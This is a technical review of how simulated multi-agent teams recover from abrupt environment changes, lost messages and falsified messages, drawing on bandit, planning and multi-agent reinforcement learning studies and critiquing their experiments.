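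The evidence threshold mostly affects the second delay. A low threshold lets agents recover quickly but makes them more likely to choose a wrong explanation, which they soon have to abandon. Alshammari and Bennis suggest choosing the threshold that maximises the probability of being right multiplied by the time left before the next change. If changes come 1,000 steps apart, a threshold that gives 80% accuracy after 100 steps scores 0.8 × 900 = 720. One that gives 95% after 200 steps scores 760, and one that gives 99% after 400 steps scores 594.

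In the simulations, higher thresholds increased both recovery time and durability, as expected. At the highest thresholds, though, the agents kept their beliefs until the end of the run. Durability then only measured how many steps were left after recovery, so the team that recovered sooner appeared more durable.

### Twelve agents and one change

The test is a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which agents repeatedly choose among actions whose average rewards they don't know. Twelve agents in a ring each choose one of 16 actions at every step, for 2,500 steps. The average rewards lie between 0.1 and 1.2 and are the same for all agents. The rewards agents receive also include noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1. At step 1,400 the averages change abruptly and a different action becomes the best. Alshammari and Bennis ran each setting 10 times.

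The test compared four methods. Two are baselines that use discounted upper confidence bounds. An agent estimates each action's average reward, adds a bonus that is larger for actions with less data, and picks the action with the highest total. At every step it also multiplies the weight of its old data by a factor, here 0.998, so that older data gradually count for less. The agents work alone in one baseline, and in the other they average their counts and reward totals with both neighbours at every step.

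The other two methods use the belief procedure. In the low-message version, agents learn about rewards separately and contact one another only to announce a change of belief. In the combined version, they also share their reward data constantly and pool their evidence about what has changed.

At both noise levels, the combined version recovered fastest and lost the least reward over the whole run. The low-message version also recovered faster than both baselines. Agents spent almost all of the recovery time correcting their beliefs, then chose good actions within a few steps. Each explanation they can choose from includes the average reward for each of the 16 actions, so an agent that has picked the right explanation already knows which action to take. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about action recovery as a separate problem.

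The test also leaves out conflicts between actions. Any number of agents can choose the same action without reducing one another's reward, so the test does not model the conflict that arises when two drones with the same correct map fly to the same cell.

### When sharing slows recovery

Agents that rely on forgetting are slow to respond to a change. Suppose an agent has long used an action worth 1.2, whose value suddenly drops to 0.5, while another action is worth 0.9. With a forgetting factor of 0.998, and ignoring the bonus, the agent's estimate for the first action stays above 0.9 for about 280 steps. A factor of 0.990 would shorten this to 56 steps. When Alshammari and Bennis varied the factor for the constantly sharing team, they found that faster forgetting sped up recovery but made the agents' choices less accurate afterwards, a trade-off similar to the one in adaptive social learning.

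Pooling old data can make the problem worse. In the less noisy runs, the team that constantly shared data lost more reward overall than the agents that worked alone. After the change, all 12 agents relied on the same outdated estimates. With 12 times as much data behind each estimate, the bonus for trying other actions also shrank to less than a third of its usual size. Once a few agents found the new best action, the others quickly learned of it through sharing, so the drop in reward was deeper but shorter. With noisier rewards, sharing helped overall because each agent's own data was less reliable.

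Sharing data can also lead agents to make mistakes at the same time. Before the change, the combined version sometimes raised false alarms in the less noisy runs. Because the agents used shared data, several of them raised the alarm and started exploring together, which cut the team's reward by 10% to 25% for 40 to 50 steps. The low-message agents made their mistakes at different times, and their total reward showed no visible dips.

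### Larger teams

Alshammari and Bennis repeated the noisier test with 10, 150 and 300 agents. They also added a faster low-message version, in which an agent acts on its own conclusion at once and revises it if stronger evidence arrives later. In a ring, the results were:

| Method | Steps to recover: 10 agents | 150 agents | 300 agents | Messages: 10 agents | 300 agents | Reward after recovery, 300 agents |
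|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Constant sharing | 600 | 650 | 650 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.20 |
| Low-message | 400 | 750 | 950 | 20 | 54,000 | 1.00 |
| Low-message, faster | 350 | 400 | 410 | 20 | 54,000 | 1.15 |
| Combined | 160 | 150 | 150 | 50,010 | 1,581,000 | 1.20 |

With 10 agents, the low-message version beat constant sharing while sending 20 messages instead of 50,000. This is the most useful result for a team on a poor network, because a jammer has fewer messages to block.

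The figure of 1,100 steps for agents working alone may mean that they never recovered, because it equals the number of steps left after the change. The table also uses a looser test of recovery than the four measures do. It counts a team as recovered when its average reward reaches its steady level, even if that level is low. The 300 low-message agents took 950 steps to reach a reward of 1.00, while the combined version reached 1.20 in 150 steps. The 950 steps, and the 750 for 150 agents, exceed the 724 that the designer's limits allow for beliefs and actions together.

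The time information takes to travel round the ring, which Alshammari and Bennis give as the reason for the slowdown, can explain only part of it. The longest route grows from 5 links to 150, which adds 145 steps of travel, but recovery took 550 steps longer. Agents in the standard version also wait that long before updating, which could add another 145 steps. In a small-world network, where long-range links keep routes short, recovery still slowed from 360 steps with 10 agents to 800 with 300.

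Competing announcements may explain some of the rest. Each announcement crosses every link once, so the message totals correspond to about 2 announcements in the ring of 10 and 180 in the ring of 300. The faster version sends just as many announcements but doesn't wait, and its recovery time barely grew.

The paper's figures for messages per agent are wrong for the larger teams, apparently because every total was divided by 10 rather than by the number of agents. It lists 60 messages per agent per step for constant sharing among 300 agents, but the correct figure is 2, one to each neighbour.

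### A head start for the belief-based agents

The comparison favours the belief-based methods because they choose from a preset list of possible worlds that always includes the true one, while the baselines must relearn the rewards by trial and error. It is also a poor test of resilience in the sense of recovery from shocks that nobody modelled, because every shock here was modelled in advance. A fairer test would use a change that matched nothing on the list.

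The second advantage is that neither baseline tries to detect changes. *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Cheng and Maghsudi, 2023) had already combined cooperative upper confidence bounds with a change detector. Each agent discards its old data and starts again if at least half of its neighbours have recently detected a change. On synthetic data with three agents, this vote cut the false alarm rate from 0.024% to 0.002% and the average delay from 107 steps to 63, but correct detections also fell from 108 to 93 out of 120. A comparison with this method would show how much of the newer paper's gain comes from its belief procedure and how much from detecting the change.

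Cheng and Maghsudi also found that, on the synthetic data, a method that keeps only recent data did worse when agents shared than when they didn't. This makes the similar result in the newer paper less likely to be a quirk of one simulation.

### Perfect links and honest agents

Alshammari and Bennis describe their test as decision-making under "abrupt network stressors", such as a strong new source of interference, but the simulated interference changes only which action has the highest reward. No run includes a failed link, a delayed message or an agent that lies. They assume that every message arrives within one step, and leave unreliable communication to future work. A real transmitter that made channel 3 unusable might also block the messages that the drones need to agree on channel 7.

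The low-message version could be fragile in that case because it has so few messages to lose. The broadcast rule gives each message a lifetime equal to the greatest distance between any two agents in the undamaged network, which is 6 links in a ring of 12. If one link fails, the ring becomes a line whose ends are 11 links apart. A message from one end would expire before it reached the last five agents, even though a working route to them still existed. Those agents would have to detect the change themselves. A longer lifetime would fix this fault, but it wouldn't help if the network were partitioned.

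A more serious gap is that one agent can win by lying, because the team adopts whichever explanation comes with the largest claimed lead. W-MSR, by contrast, discards extreme values. The signature proves who made a claim but not that it is true, and an honest agent with a faulty sensor could mislead the team in the same way. The others might later notice that their predictions were failing again and start a new search, but a liar could answer every search with another false claim. A vote such as Cheng and Maghsudi's would be harder for one agent to control, provided that its neighbours also heard from other agents.

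### Related tests with changing links or false data

*Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) comes closest to testing abrupt changes on an unsteady network. Links appear at random in each round, and an action's reward can differ between agents. The agents seek the action with the highest average reward across the team. Changes at individual agents often cancel out in this average, so the method ignores changes detected locally and regularly compares the actions again, using equal amounts of new data from every agent.

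In one simulation, rewards at individual agents changed 249 times, but the best shared action stayed the same. Peng's method lost about 180 units of reward, compared with roughly 18,000 and 19,000 for two methods that reset after local changes. This shows a risk of letting the agent with the strongest evidence decide for everyone. If fog covers only the eastern half of the hillside, drone D can assess its own surroundings correctly and still mislead A.

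Peng also proves that two of the three delays in recovery are unavoidable in the worst case. Each time the best shared action changes, any method that performs consistently well must face situations in which its loss is at least proportional to:

- (K − 1)/Δ for gathering evidence
- N × D × Δ for spreading the news

K is the number of actions, N is the number of agents, D is the number of rounds information needs to reach every agent, and Δ is the margin by which the best action beats the next best. When Δ is small, agents need more evidence to identify the best action, but delays in sharing that evidence do less harm because a slightly worse action loses little reward. Denser graphs shortened recovery in the simulations. The guarantee assumes that information reaches every agent within a set time with high probability. Peng names unreliable graphs as a next step, and *Cooperative Bandit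 Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (2026) also leaves unreliable communication to future work.

Other researchers have studied lossy links with rewards that stay the same, so late messages never go out of date. *One More Step Towards Reality* (2021) gives separate algorithms for failing links and for messages with random delays. In *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let each link work with probability p at each step, independently of the others. The part of their upper limit on lost reward that is due to the network grows roughly as 1/p, so halving the reliability of poor links about doubles that part. Their simulations of up to 16 agents also showed smaller losses as p rose.

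False data can do far more damage than missing data. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that when all agents have the same set of actions, an attacker who corrupts one agent's observations can make the whole team choose the attacker's preferred action almost all the time. The average amount of corruption needed per round also falls as the run gets longer.

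Hu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, defend against Byzantine neighbours by filtering reward estimates much as W-MSR filters values. Agents use only what their direct neighbours send, which avoids false relays. They prove that honest agents still benefit from cooperating if fewer than half of each honest agent's neighbours are Byzantine and the agents know an upper limit on that share.

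In a small simulated network with two Byzantine agents, the method did better than an earlier cooperative defence, but only about as well as agents running a good algorithm without communicating. Hu and colleagues expect cooperation to help in larger networks, where each agent has more honest neighbours to learn from, but they did not simulate one.

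## Simulated teams that lose messages

An honest agent that stops hearing from a teammate still has to choose its next move. It can keep to its share of the tasks, replan as if the teammate were gone, estimate what the teammate would have sent, or act in a way that works whatever the teammate is doing. Researchers have simulated all four responses, and how well each works depends partly on how the simulation drops messages.

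### Two ways to lose half the messages

In the simplest model, each message vanishes with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, ten messages in a row all vanish with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001.

The Gilbert–Elliott model represents bursts of losses, such as those caused by a ridge, with a link that switches between a good state and a bad one. Suppose every message gets through in the good state and none in the bad state, the link spends half its time in each, and a bad step follows a bad step 95% of the time. The average loss is again 50%, but the probability that ten messages in a row all vanish is now

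0.5 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.32

With these bursts, a silence lasts 20 steps on average, compared with 2 when losses are independent. If a team gives up on a teammate after ten missed messages, the chance that it has given up on a working teammate at a random moment is almost one in three with these bursts, compared with one in 1,000 with independent losses.

### Dividing tasks by auction

Agents can share out tasks without a controller by bidding for them. A widely used method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009. Each agent keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it, and repeats three steps:

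1. **Bid.** The agent adds tasks to its own bundle one at a time. It picks the task that adds the most value to its route, as long as its bid beats the highest one on its list.
2. **Compare.** It exchanges lists with its neighbours and keeps the higher bid for each task. Time stamps show which information is newer.
3. **Release.** If another agent has outbid it for a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because its later bids assumed that it would be doing the earlier task.

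The auction ends when the lists stop changing. Choi and co-authors proved that agents on a connected network reach a conflict-free assignment. Its value is at least half that of the best possible assignment, provided that the tasks an agent already has never make another task more valuable to that agent.

A lost bid leads to duplicated work. If C bids 8 for cell 40 and D bids 5, but C's bid never reaches D, both drones search the cell. A lost release leaves a cell unsearched. Suppose D has recorded C as the winner of cell 40. B then outbids C for cell 38, which C had added before cell 40, so C drops both cells. If news of the release never reaches D, D still lists C as the winner of cell 40, and nobody searches it.

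Repeating messages helps much less when losses come in bursts. If agents send each of 1,000 bids ten times in a row over links that lose half their messages, about one bid never arrives when losses are independent, compared with about 315 when they follow the burst pattern above. The agents could also let claims expire, so that D takes over cell 40 after a minute of silence from C. This prevents abandoned tasks but causes duplicated ones whenever C is only out of range. In a search, duplicating a task usually does less harm than abandoning it.

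*Auctions for Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Communication Limited Environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compared six auction methods over simulated links that ranged from perfect to useless, with both independent and bursty losses. Many of the methods performed similarly over perfect links but degraded differently as the links got worse, so the best choice depended on how reliable communication was. Announcing earlier winners again in later rounds was an easy way to improve multi-round auctions. These auctions used an auctioneer to collect bids, so the results may not carry over to the bundle algorithm.

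### Planning with fewer partners

Monte Carlo tree search plans by trying out many possible futures. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of actions. An agent repeatedly follows a promising branch, extends it by one action, simulates the rest of the mission and uses the result to update the scores along the branch. In Dec-MCTS, a decentralised version, agents tell one another which sequences they are likely to follow, and each scores its own plans by what they add:

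score of a plan = team reward with the plan − team reward without it

This keeps two drones from choosing the same cell, because the second one would add nothing.

The same score misleads the survivors when agents disappear. *Survive and Thrive* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with diminishing returns, where an extra visit adds less the more the team has already covered. It proves that when a teammate fails, a survivor's score for its current plan stays the same or rises. For example, drone B is heading for a wood worth 100 points and drone A for a gully worth 1. If B crashes, A's plan still scores 1, so the score gives A no sign that anything is wrong. The wood's value in A's tree is also still about zero, because B was going to cover it. Unless A happens to try that branch again, the team earns 1 point instead of 100. The wood could be worth any amount, so the result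 can be arbitrarily far below the best possible one.

Attritable MCTS, or A-MCTS, scores each plan by the reward of the whole team. When B crashes, the score of A's gully plan falls from 101 to 1, which gives A a reason to try other branches. The drawback is that A's scores now also vary with its guesses about what everyone else will do. A-MCTS steadies them with a procedure called regret matching:

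1. After every 100 rounds of planning, each agent sends the others its 10 best paths.
2. Each agent then simulates a game among all of them, picking one path for every agent at random.
3. It calculates how much more the team would have earned if one agent had taken a different path. This is the regret for not taking that path, and paths with more accumulated regret become more likely in the next round of the game.
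4. The most likely paths form a joint plan. Agents exchange their joint plans and adopt the one with the highest reward.
5. Each agent assumes that the others will follow this plan while it extends its own tree.

If an agent misses too many messages in a row, the others treat it as lost. They restart the game without it but keep their trees.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the game settles on a Nash equilibrium, a joint plan that no agent can improve by changing its own path alone. Such an equilibrium doesn't always maximise the team's reward, although they state that it does. Suppose A can search a wood worth 2 or a gully worth 1, and B can reach only the wood or a bare slope worth nothing. If A takes the wood and B the slope, the team earns 2, and neither agent can raise that total by moving alone. With A in the gully and B in the wood, the team would earn 3. Comparing several joint plans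 and keeping the best makes such outcomes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

In the simulations, 20 underwater vehicles collected data from 200 sensors or inspected 200 oil rigs, and between 10% and 90% of the vehicles failed at random times. A failed vehicle's data was lost with it. The baseline was a central plan for the whole team, made before the mission and never revised. With perfect links, A-MCTS consistently did better than this baseline and the other decentralised methods. With acoustic links that failed more often over longer distances, it collected only about 10% more than the fixed central plan.

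The variant of Dec-MCTS that used the team's reward without regret matching did worst of all, so changing the reward alone isn't enough. Resetting the trees after each failure did better than ordinary Dec-MCTS only when more than half the vehicles failed, even though the simulation notified the agents of every failure. A simpler version of A-MCTS, in which agents choose paths greedily one after another, did about as well as the full method over the acoustic links. Vehicles too far apart to exchange plans were largely working alone, so a better way of combining plans made little difference.

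### Predicting what was not received

An agent can also estimate the contents of a missing message and act as if it had arrived. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) use a model in which agent i receives agent j's observation with probability p_ij at each step. In the experiments, all links have the same probability p.

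Their starting point is MARO, an earlier method in which each agent runs a neural network that predicts how everyone's observations will change from one step to the next. The agent uses real observations when they arrive and predictions when they don't. The network learns from the team's own training, which includes many random moves and strategies that the agents later drop. Standard MARO gives all of these steps equal weight. The value-aware version instead weights each step in proportion to

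max(0, 1 + λ × advantage)

The advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the agents' average result in that situation. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a step with an advantage of 0.5 counts 1.5 times as much as an average step, and a step with an advantage of −1 or less doesn't count at all. The predictor's training therefore gives more weight to the moves that the trained team is likely to make.

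Kafadar and colleagues compared the two versions on five navigation tasks with two to four agents. The table gives average returns, where values closer to zero are better:

| Task | No messages: standard | No messages: value-aware | 20% arrive: standard | 20% arrive: value-aware | All arrive: value-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −102.6 | −37.5 | −35.9 | −26.3 | −24.3 |
| SimpleSpreadXY, 4 agents | −1264.4 | −1133.6 | −981.7 | −937.0 | −834.4 |
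| SimpleSpreadXY, 2 agents | −213.8 | −188.9 | −171.4 | −163.5 | −153.8 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −422.0 | −424.6 | −421.5 | −423.5 | −423.4 |
| SpeakerListener | −27.0 | −27.4 | −26.6 | −29.0 | −27.2 |

The weighting helped on the three tasks where standard MARO lost a lot of reward when messages went missing. In one of these, HearSee, one agent sees the target but not its own position, and the other sees positions but not the target. When no messages arrived, the new version recovered about 83% of the reward that standard MARO lost on this task. On the other two tasks, missing messages did little harm, and the new version did slightly worse than standard MARO.

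The paper's headline gain of more than 20% depends heavily on HearSee. Averaged over both levels of loss, the gain on the two SimpleSpreadXY tasks is about 8%. The weighting may not explain all of the gain, because the value-aware predictor also learned from batches of 10 instead of 32. The paper reports the spread of the returns but not the number of training runs.

*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds a predictor called Herald to a team that has already learned to work over perfect links. This avoids training a team from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. The agents exchange compressed summaries of what they have seen, along with their last actions. Herald runs on the receiving agent and sends no extra messages. It keeps a running memory of the team's behaviour and uses this and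 any messages that did arrive to fill in the missing ones. A separate component screens out false messages.

Herald also estimates each prediction's reliability as a confidence between 0 and 1. The receiver normally weights its teammates' messages by relevance. Herald multiplies the weight of a predicted message by its confidence before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so a prediction with a confidence of 0.5 counts half as much as an equally relevant real message.

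Herald first learns from 240 simulated battles in which the team communicated perfectly, with messages deleted afterwards. It then learns from another 240 in which the agents act on its predictions, because its mistakes lead the team into situations that the first set doesn't contain. Without this second stage, performance on one task fell by 5 percentage points.

The tests used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's own AI. Each link independently lost 90% of its messages. Hu and colleagues ran every method on the same 1,000 battles per task, with these percentages of wins:

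| Task (number of agents) | No loss | Herald | MATCH | Reuse last message | Ignore missing messages | No messages at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m (8) | 81.8 | 79.2 | 75.8 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 51.6 |
| 2s3z (5) | 80.8 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 50.6 |
| 3s_vs_3z (3) | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 70.9 |
| 5m_vs_6m (5) | 39.3 | 30.1 | 15.2 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 2.5 |
| corridor (6) | 57.9 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 16.5 | 13.5 | 6.1 |

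On average, Herald kept 92% of the win rate achieved with perfect links, compared with 77% for MATCH, another recent predictor, and 60% for ignoring missing messages. On 5m_vs_6m, where the team is outnumbered, Herald kept 77%. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most about 3 percentage points either way, but they cover only variation between battles, not between trained copies of Herald.

Agents often did badly when they replaced a lost message with the last one received, although this is the obvious and simple remedy. On 5m_vs_6m, teams that did this won fewer battles than teams that sent no messages at all. An agent that reuses an old message treats outdated information as current, which it would avoid by ignoring the missing sender.

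The results show that Herald works better than MATCH when added to an already trained team, but not that it would beat a team trained with MATCH from the start. MATCH is meant to train together with the team over lossy links, but Hu and colleagues kept the team fixed and trained only the predictor. When they briefly trained both together, win rates were 1% or less.

### Choosing well without hearing

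Agents that can't hear one another and value the same targets tend to choose the same one. Random choices spread them out, but waste effort when communication works. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *Randomization to Balance Performance under Nominal and Compromised Communication*, ask whether one fixed amount of randomness can serve both situations. Their agents take turns to choose a target a with a probability proportional to

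e^(u(a)/τ)

If communication works, u(a) is the value the target would add to the team's total, given the others' choices. If it fails, the agent acts as if it were alone, so u(a) is the target's own value. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Near zero, an agent almost always picks the target with the highest u(a), and at high temperatures it picks almost evenly among the targets.

Hill and colleagues prove that for any given set of agents and targets, some temperature keeps the team's result as close as desired to the best possible when communication works, and above zero when it doesn't. The second guarantee is weak because the result may be barely above zero. They also prove that no rule for choosing the temperature can guarantee any fixed minimum in every case. If each agent has very many nearly worthless options, a high temperature spreads its choices over those, while a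 low one sends every agent to the same valuable target.

Their numerical example has 100 agents. One always covers a target worth 1. Each of the others can choose that target or one of its own, of which one is worth 0.75, one is worth 0.25 and 25 are worth 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.107, the team gets 97% of the best possible total when communication works. Without communication, the formulas give about 10%, up from about 1% with almost no randomness. Raising the temperature to 0.25 would increase the total without communication to about 22% of the best, but reduce the total with communication to about 44%. If the agents could agree on default targets before setting out, they would do far better without any messages, so randomness makes most sense when the targets aren't known in advance.

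Agents that know when they are connected can switch between plans. In the semi-decentralised model by Al-Husseini and colleagues, connected agents pool their memories and follow a joint plan, while each disconnected agent follows a local plan based on its own memory. Agents' actions can affect when they next make contact. The planner computes both kinds of plan together in advance, so an agent's local plan can take account of where it might regain contact.

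The value of the best plan was calculated for several small problems. In a seven-step medical evacuation by aircraft and boats, switching between joint and local plans had a value of 6.36, compared with 6.62 for permanent central control and 3.27 for permanent local control. With only six steps, all three had values of about 3.2, so the benefit of communication can depend on whether there is time to use it.

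Where agents can make contact matters too. In a six-step Mars exploration problem, allowing contact at the drill sites raised the value from 18.62 to 20.06, almost the 20.07 of central control. Allowing it at the survey sites instead added nothing. These values are exact, so there is no variation between runs. However, the planner must be given the chances of contact in advance.

In *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), robots switch without this knowledge. Three simulated robots track three moving targets among hidden zones that block sensors or radios. Robots plan together while they are in contact. If a robot temporarily loses contact, it plans alone, tries to leave the zone, and shares what it has learned once it reconnects. The connected robots also become more cautious as failures increase. If one of the three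 robots is under attack, each setting that balances tracking against safety moves a third of the way from its riskiest value to its safest.

A robot that permanently loses its radio stops tracking and circles the danger zone. Teammates that can see it work out the zone's position from its path and stay away. The path replaces a radio message, so the method fails if no teammate can see the robot.

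Li and colleagues compared this method with a baseline in which robots ignored failures. In ten tests with temporary sensor failures, the adaptive team's estimates stayed accurate, while the baseline robots' estimates became useless. The adaptive team also did better when radios failed. The baseline robots neither avoided the zones nor warned one another about them, so the comparison shows that reacting to failures helps, but not that this method is the best way to react.

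In collision avoidance, a robot that acts on an outdated guess can crash. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) trained simulated robots that each see only their nearest neighbour and learn what to tell the others. At every step, a robot plans a short series of moves, makes the first one and uses the rest as the starting point for its next plan. If messages stop, the robot continues from its previous plan and can adjust that plan to what it sees.

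With messages, 97% of robots in teams of four reached their goals without a collision, compared with 31% for a version without communication. Both figures are averages over ten scenarios and four random seeds. A simpler policy that also used no messages achieved 62%. The 31% therefore partly reflects a design that relies on communication, so the 66-point gap overstates how much messages help teams in general.

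Koirala and Campbell then turned off all messages for part of each run, with 50 runs of four robots at each level of message loss. None of the robots had trained with missing messages. Success declined gradually as the share of steps without messages grew. In an example layout, all four robots still reached their goals with messages off for 75% of the steps, but only one did at 95%. If the steps without messages were chosen at random, the average gap between messages would last 4 steps at 75% and 20 steps at 95%, so the plan a robot fell back on would often be much older at 95%.

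### Tests with bursts and partitions

These studies make messages disappear in quite different ways:

| Source | What stops the messages | Bursts | Partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Permanent failures, and distance | Possible while vehicles stay far apart | Possible, but not tested separately |
| Kafadar and colleagues | Independent losses | No | Only with every agent alone |
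| Hu and colleagues | Independent losses, and a two-state link | Mild | No |
| Hill and colleagues | Complete loss of communication | No | Only with every agent alone |
| Al-Husseini and colleagues | The agents' situation and actions | Possible while agents are away from contact points | Single agents cut off |
| Li and colleagues | Danger zones | Yes, while a robot is in a zone | Single robots cut off |
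| Koirala and Campbell | All messages off for a share of steps | Not specified | Only with every agent alone |

Herald has the most direct test of bursts, and it kept its advantage over the simpler methods. But its bursts were short, because the correlation between one step and the next was 0.3. At 90% loss, that lengthens the average silence from 10 steps to about 14. The burst pattern in the 50% example has a correlation of 0.9, which at 90% loss would give an average silence of 100 steps.

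Independent losses are also easier to handle because they rarely cut an agent off from all its teammates at once. In a team of six that loses 90% of its messages, an agent has about a 0.5% chance of hearing from nobody for ten steps in a row. Herald can use the few messages that do arrive to estimate the rest. But if the C–D link failed, drone A would receive nothing to correct its predictions about D, E and F until the link returned.

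The methods that allow for agents being cut off assume that one group stays connected and every other agent works alone. Losing the C–D link would instead leave two groups of three, each able to make a joint plan and likely to treat the other as lost. None of these simulations deliberately splits a team into two functioning groups and then reunites them.

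## Simulated teams that receive false messages

Agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error often learn their own way of communicating as well. Because nobody designed this language, false messages in it are especially hard to spot.

### Messages without agreed meanings

Programmers can decide in advance what a message contains, such as "cell 40 clear". In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents can instead learn what to send. Each agent's neural network turns its observations into a short list of numbers, called a vector, and broadcasts it to teammates, whose own networks use it to choose their actions. Training adjusts senders and receivers together to raise the team's reward. If drone D happens to send a high third number whenever it sees something red, and flying drone C east then raises the reward, C learns to fly east when that number is high. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent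 Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) applied this approach to agents protecting a simulated computer network. The agents took longer to train because they had to learn messages as well as actions, but they learned to coordinate their responses to threats that had gone undetected.

C can check "cell 40 clear" against its own map, but it can't do that with an unexplained vector of numbers. Hu and colleagues, who built the Herald predictor, point out that a receiver therefore has little basis for telling a manipulated vector from a real one. Training adds to the problem if every message C received during it was honest, because relying on messages then always helped and C had no reason to learn to doubt them.

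One response is to make the messages readable. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, give every object, attribute and value its own random vector. The sender combines these into one message by fixed rules, and the receiver can reverse the steps to look up, say, the position of a particular enemy. In their simulations, the method did better than competing methods over a range of noisy channels. An attacker who knows the code could still send a readable false message, but the receiver could compare it with its own observations.

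### What the attacker controls and knows

An attacker may alter one message or several, either slightly or completely. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) object in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* that much earlier work on attacks considers only slight changes, even though replacing one word in a sentence can be a large change numerically and still look normal. Their attacker can replace up to C of the messages that one victim receives at each step with any content it chooses.

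An attack's effect also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model and can work out which changes would affect its decisions, while a black-box attacker doesn't know the model. An attacker with a fixed strategy might send random numbers throughout, while an adaptive one learns which messages work. If the victim flies to the average of the positions it receives, for example, the adaptive attacker may learn to send extreme positions. Sun and colleagues trained an adaptive attacker to minimise the victim's reward, and some undefended victims then did worse than agents that never communicated.

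### Which messages do most damage

In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) assume a white-box attacker that makes limited changes to some of the messages reaching one agent at a time. The attacker estimates how strongly each message could influence each agent, then uses these estimates to choose which agent to attack, which messages to change and when. It also pushes that agent towards bad actions, because a different action may work just as well as the original one.

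The tests used a navigation game, two predator-prey games and two traffic games, with 3 to 20 agents. The agents either shared their observations or used RIAL, a method in which they learn when to send each of four possible messages. Each combination of game and communication method was tested with attacks in roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of steps, making 30 scenarios. The comparison attacks used six existing rules for timing attacks on single agents and chose messages at random.

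Attacking influential messages did damage similar to or greater than attacking randomly chosen ones in 29 of the 30 scenarios. The complete attack was the most effective in half of the scenarios, where it beat the comparison attacks by an average of 42% on Standen and colleagues' measure.

Timing seems to matter more than the choice of message. These are results from the larger traffic game, with shared observations and attacks in about half the steps:

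| Attack | Attacked decisions that changed | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14 |
| Earlier timing rule (MMR) | 100% | 0.16 |
| Earlier timing rule (ST) | 96% | 15.2 |
| New attack, aiming for the worst action | 99% | 18.0 |

Cars in this game can only stop or go, so changing a decision always reverses it. MMR changed every decision it attacked but caused almost no collisions, presumably because it attacked at moments when stopping or going made little difference. With the rest of the new attack unchanged, choosing messages at random did about as much damage in this game as choosing influential ones. Choosing influential messages made more difference in one predator-prey game, where it raised the loss of reward from about 15 to 18.5 at the highest attack rate.

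RIAL was much harder to disrupt. Standen and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed set of messages could also replace any altered message with the nearest valid one. In these tests, RIAL's four messages were pairs of 1s and −1s, at least 2 apart, and the attacker could move a message by at most 1. The correction would undo every change tested, unless the altered message was equally close to two or more valid ones. To get around the correction, the attacker would have to replace one valid message with another.

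None of the agents in this study had defences, and some had not learned their task well. In the navigation game, several attacks at the lowest rate raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2, apparently by disrupting the agents' poor habits.

### Training with an attacker

Adversarial training also exposes agents to false messages during training, so that they learn to act well despite them. The evidence for it is mixed. Sun and colleagues alternately trained an agent and an attacker that controlled two of its incoming messages. The agent was no more robust than one with no defence, which they attribute to the difficulty of adapting to arbitrary changes in several messages.

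Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had better results with adversarial training in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. The training reduced the damage from strong attacks but slightly worsened performance when there was no attack. The two studies used different tasks and attackers, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Hu and colleagues make the more practical objection that the defence is tied to the attacks the agents trained against. A new kind of attack may require retraining the whole team.

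### Checking messages against what an agent sees

Yu and colleagues' own defence relies on the receiver's observations. If a message reports a target at a place the agent has just searched and found empty, the message is probably false. For each possible action, the agent adds up

total preference = own preference + Σ (reliability × preference suggested by a message)

and is most likely to choose the action with the highest total. Suppose drone A's own preference for flying north over south is 1, and a message favours south by 3. At full reliability the message wins. At a reliability of 0.2 it adds only 0.6, and A still prefers north.

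A separate network estimates each message's reliability as a number between 0 and 1. It learns from examples in which a third of the messages are random, a third come from an attacker that knows the agents' models, and the rest are unchanged. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely choose without tampering. The network may therefore rate a false message as reliable if it favours that action.

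Yu and colleagues ran their tests in three games with five agents each, using four attacks that differed from those in training. They trained five teams for each setting and ran each test 500 times. Their method had the best overall results, ahead of adversarial training and a voting method. They acknowledge that it becomes less robust when messages carry information that the receiver can't get elsewhere. That is a serious weakness in a search, where the most valuable message may be about a gully that only D has seen.

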